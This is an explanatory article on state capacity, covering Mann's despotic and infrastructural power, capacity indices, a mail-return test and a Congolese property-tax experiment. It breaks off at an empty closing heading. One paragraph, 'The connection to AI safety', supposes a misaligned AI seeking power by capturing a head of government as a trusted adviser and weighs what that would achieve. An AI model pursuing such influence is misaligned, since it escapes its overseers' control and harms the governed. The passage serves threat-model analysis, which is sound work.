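# State capacity as a limit on what a leader can make government do

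## What state capacity is and how it limits a leader

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, whatever they are. It varies enormously. Some governments deduct tax from wages before workers are paid, while others lack a usable list of the people they govern. A state with low capacity is called weak, whether its leader is a dictator or a prime minister who answers to parliament. Honig, Khan and colleagues (2025) observe in *State capacity* that the Washington Consensus, the standard policy advice economists gave poor countries in the 1990s, barely covered how the state works internally. They argue that a government has to be able to implement its policies as well as choose the right ones.

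### From a signature to a result

Suppose a president decrees that everyone who owns a house in the capital must pay a yearly tax of 1 percent of its value, and no court or parliament objects. Before any money reaches the treasury, tax officials must know which houses exist, who owns them and roughly what they are worth. Collectors must deliver the bills, and the treasury must pay for their wages and transport before the tax brings in anything. If an owner refuses to pay, an official has to record the refusal, and a court or the police have to be able to punish it. Collectors also have to hand in the money they receive.

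Some houses drop out at each step, and the losses multiply. Suppose the register lists 60 percent of the houses, collectors reach 70 percent of those listed, and half of the owners they reach pay. The government then collects the tax from 21 percent of the houses (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5). If the president hires enough collectors to reach every listed house, the share rises to 30 percent, but hiring more would not raise it further because collectors don't visit unlisted houses. Economists have studied such losses in the field, for instance in an experiment with property-tax rates in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

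*State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell 2016) uses tax payment to show how a state can influence a reluctant taxpayer. If u is the value she places on an outcome, she evades when left alone because u(evade) > u(pay). A threat of punishment works if u(pay) > u(evade) − u(punishment), where u(punishment) is the value she would lose if punished. A reward works if u(pay) + u(reward) > u(evade). Persuasion works by changing u itself so that she prefers to pay. All these instruments require revenue, skilled staff and information, but in different proportions. Threats fail if the tax office cannot tell evaders from payers. Rewards require money and detailed knowledge of people's circumstances. Persuasion requires a way to reach people but no list of who has paid, and it is harder where the state does not control the media.

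Lindvall and Teorell also propose that a state's revenue, staff and information multiply, as the steps of the tax decree do, so its capacity depends mainly on whichever of the three is weakest. A state that knows nothing about its population cannot make up for this by spending more. They base the proposal on an analogy with production functions in economics. This is a sensible way to model the problem, but they do not present it as a measured result.

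### What the term leaves out

Lindvall and Teorell define state capacity as the strength of the causal link between a policy and the outcome the government intended. If two governments adopt the same policy, the one with more capacity is more likely to get what it wanted. Nobody can observe a causal link directly, so indices of capacity have to rely on resources or results.

Regime type is separate from state capacity because it concerns who controls the state. A government may be entirely under the voters' control and still be very good at making individual voters pay their taxes.

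The scope of government, or how many things it takes on, is also separate from its capacity. A government that promises free health care to everyone but delivers it to only a few has wide scope and low capacity. In *Solutions When the Solution is the Problem*, Pritchett and Woolcock (2004) recall that people argued for decades over what governments should do, from the minimal state to the socialist one, but very little over how they should do it. Schools, police and clinics were formally organized in much the same way in Rio, Moscow and Chicago.

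Capacity also differs from the will to act. Dincecco and Wang (2022), in *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy*, point out that a state does not always use all its capacity, so low tax revenue may reflect a choice. In modern policy debates, people argue over whether governments are unable or unwilling to raise more, but Dincecco and Wang think the question makes little sense for most of history, when most governments lacked the ability.

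Lindvall and Teorell treat legitimacy as an internalized motivation to obey and separate it from capacity so that they can study how the two interact. But in practice, two states with the same staff and money can get different results from the same decree, because more people comply without enforcement when they trust the government.

### Despotic and infrastructural power

The president in the example could sign the decree without asking anybody. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished this power from the power to make the decree take effect. He called the first despotic power, which is the range of actions that a state's elite can take without routine, institutionalized negotiation with groups in society. He called the second infrastructural power, which is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out political decisions throughout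 its territory.

Mann gives the example of the Red Queen from Lewis Carroll's Alice books, who can have people beheaded on a whim. But "she had difficulty in getting at you" once you were out of her sight. The leaders of a modern democracy cannot order arbitrary executions, but their tax office can assess and tax incomes at source, which Mann says no state could do before about 1850.

The two powers vary independently, so they combine in four ways.

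| Mann's type | Despotic power | Infrastructural power | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal | Low | Low | Medieval European states |
| Bureaucratic | Low | High | Modern capitalist democracies |
| Imperial | High | Low | Assyria, Persia, Rome |
| Authoritarian | High | High | Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Real states only approximate these types. Mann estimates that even the strongest feudal state in twelfth-century Europe absorbed less than 2 percent of national product. It could call out at most 10,000 to 20,000 men, sometimes for only 30 days. He doubts that any authoritarian state reached the highest level of both despotic and infrastructural power. He writes that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union "probably" gave up some infrastructural power in return for despotic power, and that neither mobilized its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

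The imperial combination applies to a weak state whose ruler faces no veto. Mann took his examples from the ancient world, but the term would also fit a president today who controls the courts and the parliament, and whose officials seldom work outside the capital.

Historically, distance kept such rulers from achieving as much as their titles suggest. Mann estimates that an army in the ancient Near East could march about 60 to 75 miles without outside supplies. Alexander and the Romans may have stretched this to nearly 100 miles, and the limit stayed there until the eighteenth century. Beyond that range, a ruler who wanted any political control had to bargain with local allies for supplies. He could still send a punitive expedition against a province that withheld tribute, so he could count on tribute and outward submission over a large area. But he could not control everyday life there,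 and even the grandest despots governed through local notables.

Absolute power can keep state capacity low. China's Qing emperors, whose dynasty fell in 1911, had much stronger rights over people and property than Western European rulers did, but they taxed lightly by comparison. *The paradox of power* (Ma and Rubin, 2017) explains this with a model of the emperor and his tax collectors. The emperor could not monitor collectors across such a large country, so ordering them to raise high taxes would have encouraged them to overtax the peasants. He also could not credibly promise them high wages for collecting high taxes, because nothing prevented him from confiscating the money later. He therefore paid them little, demanded little tax and let them take extra money unmonitored. On this account, a weak administration may suit an absolute ruler because it reassures people that he will not confiscate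 their wealth, which his promise alone would not do.

The model is plausible, but it is not the only explanation. Broadstreet, an academic blog on historical political economy, says the Qing invested so little in a tax system partly because they lacked external threats. It adds that the state left tax collection, security and even legal matters to local communities. Under either explanation, the emperor lacked revenue even though no one could veto his decisions.

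### The capacity ceiling

A simple rule expresses the limit on a leader: the result of an order is the lesser of what the leader ordered and what the state can deliver. In symbols,

result = min(order, ceiling)

where the capacity ceiling is the most that an order can achieve with the staff, information, money and enforcement the state has. Suppose the tax office can collect at most 20 million from the houses of the capital. A decree that asks for 15 million can bring in 15. A decree that asks for 40 million brings in 20, and so does a decree that asks for 100. Below the ceiling the leader's wishes decide the outcome, so a new leader, or a new adviser who changes the old leader's mind, can make a real difference. Once the orders exceed the ceiling, a still more ambitious leader changes nothing.

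The rule is a simplification. Lindvall and Teorell describe capacity in terms of probabilities, which suggests that the ceiling is not a sharp cutoff. An order far above it can also achieve less than a modest one, as when a higher tax rate leads more owners to stop paying altogether. The ceiling also changes over time. Following the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson, Lindvall and Teorell describe a government that continually chooses between spending its resources on immediate results and investing in the revenue, staff and records that will make later policies work better. But a skilled civil service takes time to build, so a leader who signs an order this year has to work with roughly the capacity she already has.

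National income is a poor guide to how much a leader can make government do. Economics Observatory compares Peru and Mongolia, which both have incomes of about $15,000 to $16,000 per head. Between 2020 and 2022, Peru had 45 percent more deaths than expected from earlier trends, while Mongolia had 1.4 percent more. Death rates in a pandemic depend on much besides the state, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

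### How the ceiling differs by task

Economics Observatory also argues that no state has a single capacity, and a leader who cannot collect a property tax may still do other things very well. Political scientists commonly distinguish extractive capacity (raising revenue), coercive capacity (keeping order and controlling territory) and administrative capacity (running policies and services). Pritchett and Woolcock divide capacity more finely, by what a task demands of the people who carry it out.

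They ask whether a task is transaction-intensive, which means it takes many separate acts by many officials, nearly always with some face-to-face contact. A small committee can draw up a month's school menus in one meeting, but serving the lunches takes cooks and cleaners who turn up every day. They also ask whether the task is discretionary, which means the person doing it must make judgments that no rulebook can fully specify and a superior can hardly check. They call discretionary tasks that are not transaction-intensive policies, transaction-intensive tasks that are not discretionary programs, and tasks that are both practices. Tasks that are neither need only procedures and rules.

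| Sector | Policies: discretion, few transactions | Programs: many transactions, little discretion | Practices: many transactions and discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Curriculum design | School lunches | Classroom teaching |
| Health | Public information campaigns | Vaccinations | Curative care |
| Law enforcement | Defining crimes in law | Directing traffic | Handling individual conflicts |
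| Central banking | Monetary policy | Clearing house | Banking regulation |

For a policy, in Pritchett and Woolcock's phrase, "10 smart people" can handle the decisions and the mechanics. A weak state's leader who can find those ten people can devalue the currency as completely as any other leader, although the economic effects may differ. A program needs thousands of staff who follow a script, so money and logistics limit how much it can do. Practices are the hardest, because officials at the center can neither write a script for them nor see whether a teacher or a doctor made the right call. The property tax involves all three. Setting the rate is a policy and delivering the bills is a program, while judging what an unusual house is worth, or whether a destitute owner deserves an exemption, comes close to a practice.

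Pritchett and Woolcock support their scheme for sorting tasks with cases from many sectors. They grant that centralized delivery had clear successes, such as the campaign against polio. They also cite a review of 12,000 public standpipes, in which the breakdown rate was 50 percent where the national water corporation did the maintenance and 11 percent where the community controlled it. Communities that took charge of their standpipes may have differed in other ways, so who did the maintenance may not explain the whole gap. Failures also occurred where intentions and resources were reasonably good, and more goodwill at the top would not have prevented those failures.

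### Inability and resistance

Orders also fail because officials refuse to carry them out, and from the presidential palace this can look much the same as a lack of capacity. Suppose the tax office has a complete register, paid staff and working vehicles, but the finance minister blocks the tax decree because his friends own large houses. The president can get the tax collected by replacing him with a willing minister. If there is no register, replacing the minister won't help. The capacity ceiling concerns this second case, where nobody could carry out the order with the means at hand. A rough test is whether the order would still fail if every official tried in earnest to obey.

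Some cases fall between resistance and a lack of capacity. Theft by a tax collector is a capacity problem if the treasury cannot find out which collectors steal. The collector is able to do his job and chooses not to, as in resistance, but his replacement will face the same temptation and the same lack of supervision because the president is short of information and enforcement. Open refusal by a minister whom the president can identify and dismiss is resistance, not a limit on capacity.

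### The connection to AI safety

These limits matter to AI safety researchers because a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, might seek power by capturing a leader. Capture here means gaining lasting influence over a head of government's decisions, for example as a trusted adviser. The AI's gain would depend on what that leader can make happen. If the state cannot collect a property tax, an AI that dictates the president's decrees cannot collect one either, unless it also changes the tax administration. It could still obtain decisions that take a few people and no field staff, such as a devaluation. The value of capture therefore depends on which tasks serve the AI's aims and on how the gain changes with the strength of the state.

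## How state capacity is measured

Comparing what two leaders could get done requires measuring the capacity of the states they run. Most researchers combine many indicators, such as tax records and expert ratings, into an index. One team instead gave postal services around the world the same small task and counted how often they completed it.

### An index from 21 indicators

In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman (2021) built an index of state capacity for 177 countries from 1960 to 2015. They define state capacity as the ability to perform the core functions of a modern state: defending against outside threats, keeping internal order, providing the basic infrastructure an economy needs, and raising revenue. They collected 21 indicators of extractive, coercive and administrative capacity. Ten come from records and counts, and eleven are ratings by experts or by staff of the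 World Bank and a risk-rating firm.

| Dimension | Records and counts | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Total tax as a share of GDP | Efficiency of tax collection; reliance on complex taxes |
| Coercive | Military spending; soldiers and police per head; age of the state | Law and order; monopoly on force; share of territory controlled |
| Administrative | Shares of tax from income and from trade; frequency of censuses; information capacity; statistical capacity | Administrative efficiency; quality of the bureaucracy, of budgeting and of public administration; impartiality; merit hiring and careers |

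Hanson and Sigman left school enrollment and infant mortality out of their measure, partly because a government may put its effort elsewhere. They also left out corruption scores, because corruption does not directly show what an administration can do.

A simple average of the indicators would not work because the data have too many gaps. One rating covers only 1960 to 1962, and several World Bank ratings start in 2005. For a typical country and year, only 12 of the 21 exist. Hanson and Sigman therefore treat capacity as a hidden variable that leaves traces in whichever indicators happen to be available. For each indicator they assume

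x = c + λy + ε

where x is the indicator's value for a country in a given year and y is that country's hidden capacity in the same year. The constant c is the value the indicator takes when y is zero, λ is how far the indicator moves when capacity rises by one unit, and ε is error. Every indicator has its own c and λ, which stay the same for all countries and years.

Suppose a rating of the bureaucracy follows 2 + 0.8y and a census score follows 0.9 + 0.2y, where y is state capacity. A country with a rating of 2.8 and a census score of 1.0 has a capacity of 1.0 according to the first equation and 0.5 according to the second. The estimate will fall roughly between the two, and closer to whichever indicator has less error.

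The values of c and λ are unknown, so a computer estimates them together with y. It makes thousands of random draws of all the unknown values, returning most often to the combinations that fit the data best. Hanson and Sigman typically ran five separate sequences of draws, called chains. If all five settle on the same range of values, the model has converged. A country's score is the average of its draws, and their spread shows how uncertain the score is.

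The equation can also include two or three hidden variables, each with its own λ. If extractive, coercive and administrative capacity varied independently, a model with three might have separated them. Only the model with one hidden variable converged consistently. With two or three, the chains typically reached different estimates, so the data were not enough to identify the extra variables. Hanson and Sigman take this as consistent with their view that the three capacities support one another, since revenue pays for police and a tax office needs both records and the threat of force.

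That reading is reasonable, but a model can also fail to converge because the data are too sparse. A separate test in Hanson and Sigman's *The State Capacity Dataset*, the index's documentation, leaves room for doubt. They filled gaps in the data for 1995 to 2015 with estimates, then used a conventional factor analysis to look for three groups of indicators. Tax and administration formed one group, control of territory and the monopoly on force formed a second, and military spending and personnel dominated the third. None of the groups matched one of the three planned dimensions, but the result suggests that holding territory is partly separate from running an administration.

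### The scores

The index runs from −2.31 to 2.96, with a mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.95. The scores have no natural unit, but a one-point difference is about one standard deviation. In 2010 Denmark ranked first of 165 countries, followed by Norway and Finland. Somalia came last, just below the Democratic Republic of Congo and Afghanistan. Singapore ranked 22nd, which suggests that a high score does not simply reflect democracy.

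Scores change more slowly in high-scoring countries than in the rest. Between 1975 and 2015, capacity rose in most countries. Uganda, Bolivia and Rwanda had the largest increases, while Somalia, Libya and Venezuela had some of the largest declines.

Countries with similar ranks can have very different results. Peru and Mongolia ranked 59th and 56th in 2010, but their pandemic death rates differed widely. Nobody could have foreseen that gap from the ranking, although it was ten years old when the pandemic began.

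### What the mix of taxes shows

Two governments can each collect 15 percent of national income in tax while showing very different levels of administrative ability. One that takes most of it from importers at a single port needs only a few customs officers to inspect the cargo. A government that taxes the incomes of millions of people shows much more ability, because it needs records of who earns what and staff who can check them.

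Total revenue reflects political choice as well as capacity, so Hanson and Sigman also look at the mix of taxes. For a given level of taxation, they expect a larger share from income taxes to indicate higher administrative capacity and a larger share from trade taxes to indicate lower capacity. Their index includes both shares as well as the total.

The results support this only in part. The income-tax share correlates with the finished index at 0.57, below the 0.66 for total tax revenue. The share from trade taxes correlates at −0.67, so heavy reliance on customs indicates a weak state about as well as low revenue does. These figures are somewhat circular because all three indicators went into the index. A capable government can also choose its mix of taxes, and one that taxes sales heavily and incomes lightly would look weaker on the income-tax share than it is.

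One of the ratings deals with that problem. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that surveys country experts, ranks states by their main source of money. States that cannot finance themselves are at the bottom, followed by those that rely on loans and aid, then those that rely on assets such as oil. Next are states that rely on taxes on property and trade, and at the top are those that rely on taxes on sales, incomes and profits. This rating has a correlation of 0.73 with the index.

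The number of police officers per head has almost no correlation with the index (0.03). Hanson and Sigman suggest that rulers may expand their security forces because their states are weak. Such a ruler can hire more police, but the police may not keep order.

### Ten letters to each country

State capacity can be tested directly, without relying on expert opinion. In *Letter Grading Government Efficiency*, Chong, La Porta and colleagues (2014) posted letters from the United States to non-existent addresses in 159 countries, two to each of the five largest cities in each country. The cities and postcodes were real, but the businesses were invented and the streets were named after composers and Nobel laureates in economics. Each envelope carried a return address and a request to send the letter back.

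Returning undeliverable letters is a suitable task for comparing countries because every country in the sample had agreed to do it. The international postal convention requires post offices to return these letters within a month, and the sender's country pays. Postal workers can't demand a bribe from the sender, who is in the United States, and returning or discarding the letter serves no political purpose.

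About 59 percent of the letters came back, 35 percent within three months. High-income countries returned 85 percent and low-income countries 32 percent. The average time was 228 days, but Chong and colleagues treated every missing letter as if it had arrived on 4 February 2012, the day they stopped checking. Without the missing letters, the average falls to roughly 100 days, so much of the apparent delay comes from letters that never came back.

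Ten letters say little about a single country. If a post office really returns 60 percent of such letters, the standard error of its score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) ≈ 0.155

or about 15 percentage points. Nine times out of ten, that post office would return between four and eight letters. A country with eight may therefore be no better than one with four. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because two letters to the same city may pass through the same sorting office and share its fate.

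The test shows clearly that countries' post offices differ, even though it cannot rank them finely. If all 159 post offices had a true return rate of 60 percent, about seven would return nine or ten letters by chance, and probably none would return zero. The country table in Chong and colleagues' *Measures of mail efficiency* (2014) lists 50 countries that returned nine or ten and 16 that returned none.

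That explains some of the surprising ties in the table. The ranks in the last column come from the Hanson–Sigman index for 2010.

| Country | Letters returned, of 10 | Returned within 90 days | Index rank, of 165 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 10 | 2 | 113 |
| United Kingdom | 9 | 2 | 15 |
| Benin | 9 | 0 | 129 |
| Singapore | 8 | 3 | 22 |
| Zambia | 8 | 0 | 87 |
| Russia | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| Rwanda | 0 | 0 | 73 |
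| Somalia | 0 | 0 | 165 |

Chance could easily explain the tie between Benin and the United Kingdom, but it is unlikely to explain Russia's zero. A post office that returned even 40 percent of letters on average would lose all ten less than once in a hundred tries. The Russian post office seems to have been bad at this task, or indifferent to it, although Russia ranked in the top third on the index. Returning mail is a program in Pritchett and Woolcock's terms, because it involves many transactions and little discretion. A state may do it badly and still be able to police its cities.

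Across 150 countries, Hanson and Sigman found that each additional point on their index was associated with a letter return rate about 21 percentage points higher on average, with income per head held constant.

### Measures that agree until someone uses them

Seven commonly used measures of state capacity are closely correlated. They are an earlier version of the Hanson–Sigman index, the World Bank's rating of government effectiveness, Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, the Quality of Government Index from Gothenburg, V-Dem's rating of how impartially officials apply the law, and two indices of state fragility. Between 2005 and 2009, the correlations between pairs of these measures ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, and a single underlying component accounted for about 87 percent of their variation.

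Replacing one measure of state capacity with another can overturn a finding. Bäck and Hadenius (2008) studied how democracy relates to state capacity and found a J-shaped curve, in which more democracy went with lower capacity in the least democratic countries and with higher capacity in countries that were at least moderately democratic. With the earlier Hanson–Sigman index in place of their measure, the curve disappears. With V-Dem's rating, it bends the other way: more democracy goes with higher capacity in undemocratic countries and has no clear relationship with capacity in democratic ones. Carbone and Memoli (2015) found a similar J-shaped curve using another measure, but it remains strong only when one of the two fragility indices replaces that measure. These differences remain when every version of the analysis uses the same countries and years.

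High correlations can hide such differences because the measures match mainly at the extremes. Somalia scores very low on all seven and the Nordic countries very high, but scores for countries in between vary more from one measure to another. With every measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Belarus in 2009 scored 0.84 on one of the fragility indices and 0.68 on the Hanson–Sigman index, but 0.24 on government effectiveness and 0.13 on V-Dem's rating. The state kept firm control over society, but its officials were far from impartial. Russia, Egypt and Venezuela also tended to score higher on measures that include order and security than on measures of clean administration.

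How much the president of Belarus could achieve depends on what the president wants to do. The country's higher state capacity scores are probably the better guide to whether the government could suppress a protest, and its lower scores are the better guide to whether it could assess property taxes fairly.

### Do the ratings merely follow wealth?

Experts who rate bureaucracies know which countries are rich and may assume that a rich country has a good bureaucracy. Hanson and Sigman acknowledge that the economy's growth rate may also affect how raters judge a bureaucracy. Six of the seven indicators most closely correlated with their state capacity index are ratings. The index has a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of GDP per head, so the two share about 62 percent of their variation (0.79²).

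The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators are more exposed to this objection because they consist entirely of perceptions. The Bank combines 35 sources, including household and firm surveys and expert assessments, into six scores for each of more than 200 economies (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, 2025). Of the six, researchers most often use Government Effectiveness to measure state capacity. It covers perceptions of public services, the civil service, how policy is made and carried out, and the credibility of the government's decisions. It correlates at 0.91 with the Hanson–Sigman index, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because the two draw on some of the same ratings.

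Combining many sources reduces error only to the extent that they make different mistakes. The average of 35 ratings with independent errors has about one-sixth of the error of a single rating. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because the raters read the same news, the average still has more than half the error of a single rating. In an earlier *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* paper, Kaufmann and Kraay (2024) treat correlated errors as a key issue in the method. The Hanson–Sigman equation is also vulnerable to them because it gives each indicator its own error but has no term for mistakes that several raters share, so those mistakes can end up in the estimate of capacity.

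Jiang and colleagues grant that ideology, expectations and recent events can influence perceptions. They still defend using perceptions, arguing that people act on what they expect from the state and that a government can't easily manipulate a survey it does not run. However, outsiders who want to check the scores have to buy commercial data that the World Bank's replication package leaves out.

The letters provide the best evidence that the ratings reflect more than wealth. The share of letters returned did not depend on expert judgment, and the Hanson–Sigman index predicted it even among countries with similar incomes. Once the analysis included the index, income had no clear relationship with the share returned. Some bias toward rich countries may remain in the ratings.

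### Choice and uneven agencies

Low output may also reflect what a government wants. Hanson and Sigman's choice of indicators reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Military spending, for instance, has a correlation of 0.70 with their index, and a government can choose to spend more. If it doubles the army's budget before an election, its estimated capacity may rise even if its tax office and courts have not improved.

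The letter test is open to a similar objection, since a poor country's post office might sensibly put stray American mail last. Chong and colleagues reply that governments which were more democratic, more accountable and less corrupt returned more letters, even among countries with similar incomes. If throwing the letters away were good management, the better governments should have done it more often. More letters also came back where other public services worked better, for example where fewer schools complained of absent teachers. This is a good answer for the sample as a whole, but it cannot show why any particular country returned no letters.

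A national score also averages over agencies that may have little in common. Hanson and Sigman cite research on Brazil that maps an "archipelago of excellence" within its government, but they chose one score per country because they worry that finer measures would reflect a government's priorities rather than its capacity. For example, a country may have a superb vaccination service and poor roads because its leaders cared more about vaccines. A single score makes sense for comparing countries over decades, but it is less useful for judging a leader's options, which depend on the agency that must carry out an order. The World Bank (2025) warns that its indicators are often too coarse to guide particular reforms.

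*Constellations of State Fragility (2.0)* (2023), a dataset covering 2005 to 2020, is a partial step toward separate scores. It treats control of violence, provision of basic services and legitimacy as distinct functions and groups states by where they fall short. This would help with a case like Belarus, but the dataset describes whole countries rather than their agencies.

### Scores after 2015

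The Hanson–Sigman index ends in 2015. The Quality of Government Institute's *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index* page lists a November 2025 copy with no later data. The copy at Our World in Data (2023) also ended in 2015 as of July 2026, although Our World in Data expected an update that August. The index therefore does not cover the pandemic or any effect of recent technology on administration.

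Other indices cover later years. QoG, in Gothenburg, also holds a copy of O'Reilly and Murphy's index, which covers 1789 to 2021 and combines V-Dem data on fiscal capacity, control of territory, the rule of law and public goods that support markets. The Worldwide Governance Indicators now reach 2024. In December 2025 the World Bank moved them to a scale from 0 to 100 with fixed benchmark countries and recalculated every score back to 1996. The new method lets the global average change over time, so the scores can show whether governance is improving worldwide. But a researcher cannot simply add these later scores to the Hanson–Sigman series, because a jump in 2016 might come from the change of measure.

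### The share of orders that take effect

No index measures the share of a given leader's orders that take effect. Calculating it would require a list of the leader's orders, the intended result of each, and evidence of what happened afterward. Even then, the share could mislead about state capacity, because leaders choose what to order. A president who knows her tax office is useless may never sign a property-tax decree. If she confines herself to devaluations and appointments, nearly all her orders will succeed, while a more ambitious leader of a much stronger state may fail more often.

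Chong and colleagues use a rating that comes closer than most to measuring what a leader can make government do. In a survey by Dahlström, Lapuente and Teorell, experts judged how far public employees strive to implement the policies that top politicians decide. Across 103 countries, a higher rating was associated with more returned mail per postal worker, after Chong and colleagues controlled for equipment, postcode technology, the local alphabet and distance from the United States. However, the rating measures effort, and an official may try hard to carry out an order without having the money or records to do it.

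## Why weak enforcement limits what a government can tax

Where a state rarely punishes people for not paying, raising the tax rate can reduce revenue. Three economists measured the rate above which revenue falls for one tax in one city, the most direct measurement so far of a capacity ceiling.

### The campaign in Kananga

Kananga, a city of 1.6 million people, is the capital of Kasaï-Central province in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Average household income there is about $106 a month, and the provincial government collects roughly $0.30 in tax per person per year. In 2016 it began collecting property tax door to door, which raised the share of owners who paid from under 1 percent to 11 percent. Fighting between a militia and the national army stopped nearly all tax collection in 2017. Before the next campaign, in 2018, the governor and his officials wondered whether a lower tax might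 bring in more money. The governor had recently asked residents for voluntary contributions to a development fund, set at about half the usual property tax, and he thought the response was good.

*The State Capacity Ceiling on Tax Rates* (Bergeron, Tourek and Weigel, 2024) describes how the province tested the idea. The province had no property register, so collectors went from house to house in pairs to make one. They wrote an identification number on the door or wall and gave the owner a letter with the amount due. The collectors then had a month to return and collect the tax. Owners could not pay only part of it. Those who missed the deadline owed two and a half times as much and could be summoned to court, but the authorities rarely pursued homeowners.

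The province charges a flat fee because it has no up-to-date property valuations. Owners of houses built from non-durable materials, which make up 89 percent of the total, normally owed 3,000 Congolese francs a year (about $2), and owners of more solid houses owed 13,200 francs (about $9). Bergeron and colleagues estimate that the fee came to 0.34 percent of the average property's value, a higher rate than homeowners pay in Hawaii.

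In the experiment, each of 38,028 properties was randomly assigned either the usual bill or one 17, 33 or 50 percent lower. Each group had between 9,200 and 9,700 properties, spread across 351 neighborhoods. The letters did not mention the usual fee or a discount.

### What the four bills brought in

| Bill, as a share of the usual one | Bill for an ordinary house (francs) | Owners who paid | Rate × compliance (usual bills per 100 owners) | Actual revenue per owner (francs) |
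|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 5.6% | 5.6 | 217 |
| 83% | 2,500 | 6.7% | 5.6 | 196 |
| 67% | 2,000 | 10% | 6.7 | 253 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 13% | 6.5 | 246 |

The fourth column multiplies the rate by compliance, the share of owners who paid. For every 100 owners charged the usual bill, 5.6 paid, so the province received the equivalent of 5.6 usual bills. When the bill was a third lower, 10 in 100 owners paid, each at 67 percent of the usual bill, so the province received the equivalent of 6.7 usual bills.

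Actual revenue follows much the same pattern. Cutting the bill by a third raised revenue by 16 percent, and cutting it by half raised it by 13 percent. The 17 percent cut seems to have lost money, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The loss came from the solid houses, which were few and where a single payment was worth more than four times as much as one from other houses.

The two higher bills therefore brought in less than the two lower ones, whereas the simple min(order, ceiling) rule implies that all four would bring in the same amount. The ceiling was also very low. At the usual rates, the province billed owners about 4,100 francs on average and received 217. The best of the four bills raised the average received only to 253.

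### Finding the revenue-maximizing rate

The best bill might lie between the ones the province tried. To look for it, Bergeron and colleagues first assume that compliance falls in a straight line as the bill rises:

compliance = a − bT

where T is the bill as a share of the usual one, a is the percentage of owners who would pay if the bill were close to zero, and b is how many percentage points compliance falls as T goes from 0 to 1. The straight line that best fits the four percentages in the table has a ≈ 20.3 and b ≈ 15.3. Revenue per 100 owners, counted in usual bills, is the rate times compliance:

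R = T(a − bT) = aT − bT²

Revenue peaks where a small change in T no longer alters it, which is where a − 2bT = 0. The revenue-maximizing rate is therefore

T = a/(2b) = 20.3/30.6 ≈ 0.66

or 66 percent of the usual bill.

Counting gains and losses gives the same answer. At the usual bill, the line predicts that 5 owners in 100 pay. If the province raises the bill by one percent, those five pay an extra 0.05 of a usual bill in total. But about 0.15 owners in 100 stop paying altogether, so the province loses about 0.15 of a bill, three times what it gains. At 66 percent of the usual bill, about 10 owners in 100 pay. The same small increase then gains 0.10 of a usual bill from those who keep paying and loses 0.10 from those who stop.

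Bergeron and colleagues also get 66 percent when they fit the line to the individual records. A curve fits somewhat better and puts the peak at about 55 percent. Both estimates put the peak well below the existing rate, but the best cut could be anywhere from a third to nearly a half.

The straight line is less reliable for estimating how much money a cut would bring in. It predicts that 5.0 percent of owners pay the usual bill, when 5.6 percent did, so it understates revenue at the existing rate. It also predicts that cutting the rate to the peak would raise revenue by about 35 percent, but the 33 percent cut, which is almost exactly at that peak, raised it by 16 percent.

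### How enforcement moves the peak

An owner in Bergeron and colleagues' model pays if

m + pf > T

where T is now her bill in francs. The term m is what paying is worth to her for other reasons, such as a sense of duty or pressure from neighbors. The chance of punishment as she sees it is p, and f is what she thinks the punishment would cost her. Suppose she sees a one-in-five chance of losing 5,000 francs. The threat is worth 1,000 francs to her, so she pays a bill of 3,000 only if m is above 2,000. If the collector convinces her that the chance is two in five, the threat is worth 2,000, and she will pay the same bill if m is above 1,000.

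Better enforcement should therefore raise compliance at any given bill, which increases *a*. If three more owners in 100 paid at every bill size, *a* would rise to 23.3 and the revenue peak would move from 66 to 76 percent of the usual bill. The peak need not rise if enforcement works only on small bills, so evidence is needed to show whether better enforcement raises it.

Late in the tax campaign, some letters warned that refusal to pay could lead to an audit and investigation, either by the provincial tax ministry or by the neighborhood chief. Others said only that paying was important. The warning raised compliance by 1.6 percentage points. The revenue-maximizing rate was 55.4 percent of the usual bill among owners who got the plain message and 77.9 percent, or 41 percent higher, among those who got the warning.

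This comparison covers only 2,665 properties, so it is much less precise than the main result. The warning probably worked by making punishment seem more likely, although only the version that named the ministry clearly changed owners' survey answers about how likely it was. Punishment remained rare, and Bergeron and colleagues observed only one campaign. The warning might become less effective once owners notice that nothing happens to neighbors who ignore it.

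Each month the province paired its 44 state tax collectors at random and sent each pair to two randomly chosen neighborhoods. A collector who did well across many partners and neighborhoods was therefore probably good at the job rather than lucky with the assignment. The better collectors visited more often, and the owners they dealt with thought punishment for not paying was more likely. The tax rate that would raise the most revenue was also higher in the neighborhoods where they worked. Bergeron and colleagues estimate that replacing the weakest quarter of collectors with average ones would raise this revenue-maximizing rate from 67 to 95 percent of the usual bill.

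Random error might have produced part of the link between a collector's ability and his revenue-maximizing tax rate, because both are estimated from the same payments. Bergeron and colleagues therefore measured ability on one half of the data and revenue-maximizing rates on the other, and the link remained. But nobody replaced the weak collectors, so the 42 percent is a prediction. Fewer than one collector in ten had a revenue-maximizing rate above the existing rate, which suggests that better recruitment alone would not have justified that rate.

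### Setting the rate and enforcement together

Bergeron and colleagues predict that the province would raise 32 percent more revenue if it cut the tax bill to 67 percent of the usual amount, the best rate for its present collectors. If it then replaced the weakest quarter of collectors without changing the bill, the total gain would be 61 percent. But the new collectors could get people to pay more, so 67 percent would now be too low. A government that foresaw this would replace the same collectors but set the bill at 95 percent of the usual amount, for a total gain of 77 percent.

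Planning the two changes together therefore yields 10 percent more revenue than making them separately (1.77/1.61 ≈ 1.10). Bergeron, Tourek and Weigel's 2023 working paper reports a 26 percent advantage from the same predictions because it compares the increases in revenue (77/61 ≈ 1.26) instead of total revenue.

These gains may be overstated, because they come from the straight-line model, which seems to exaggerate what a cut would bring in, and they leave out the cost of finding and training better collectors. Even on these figures, cutting the bill alone achieves less than half of the predicted 77 percent.

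### Other explanations for the result

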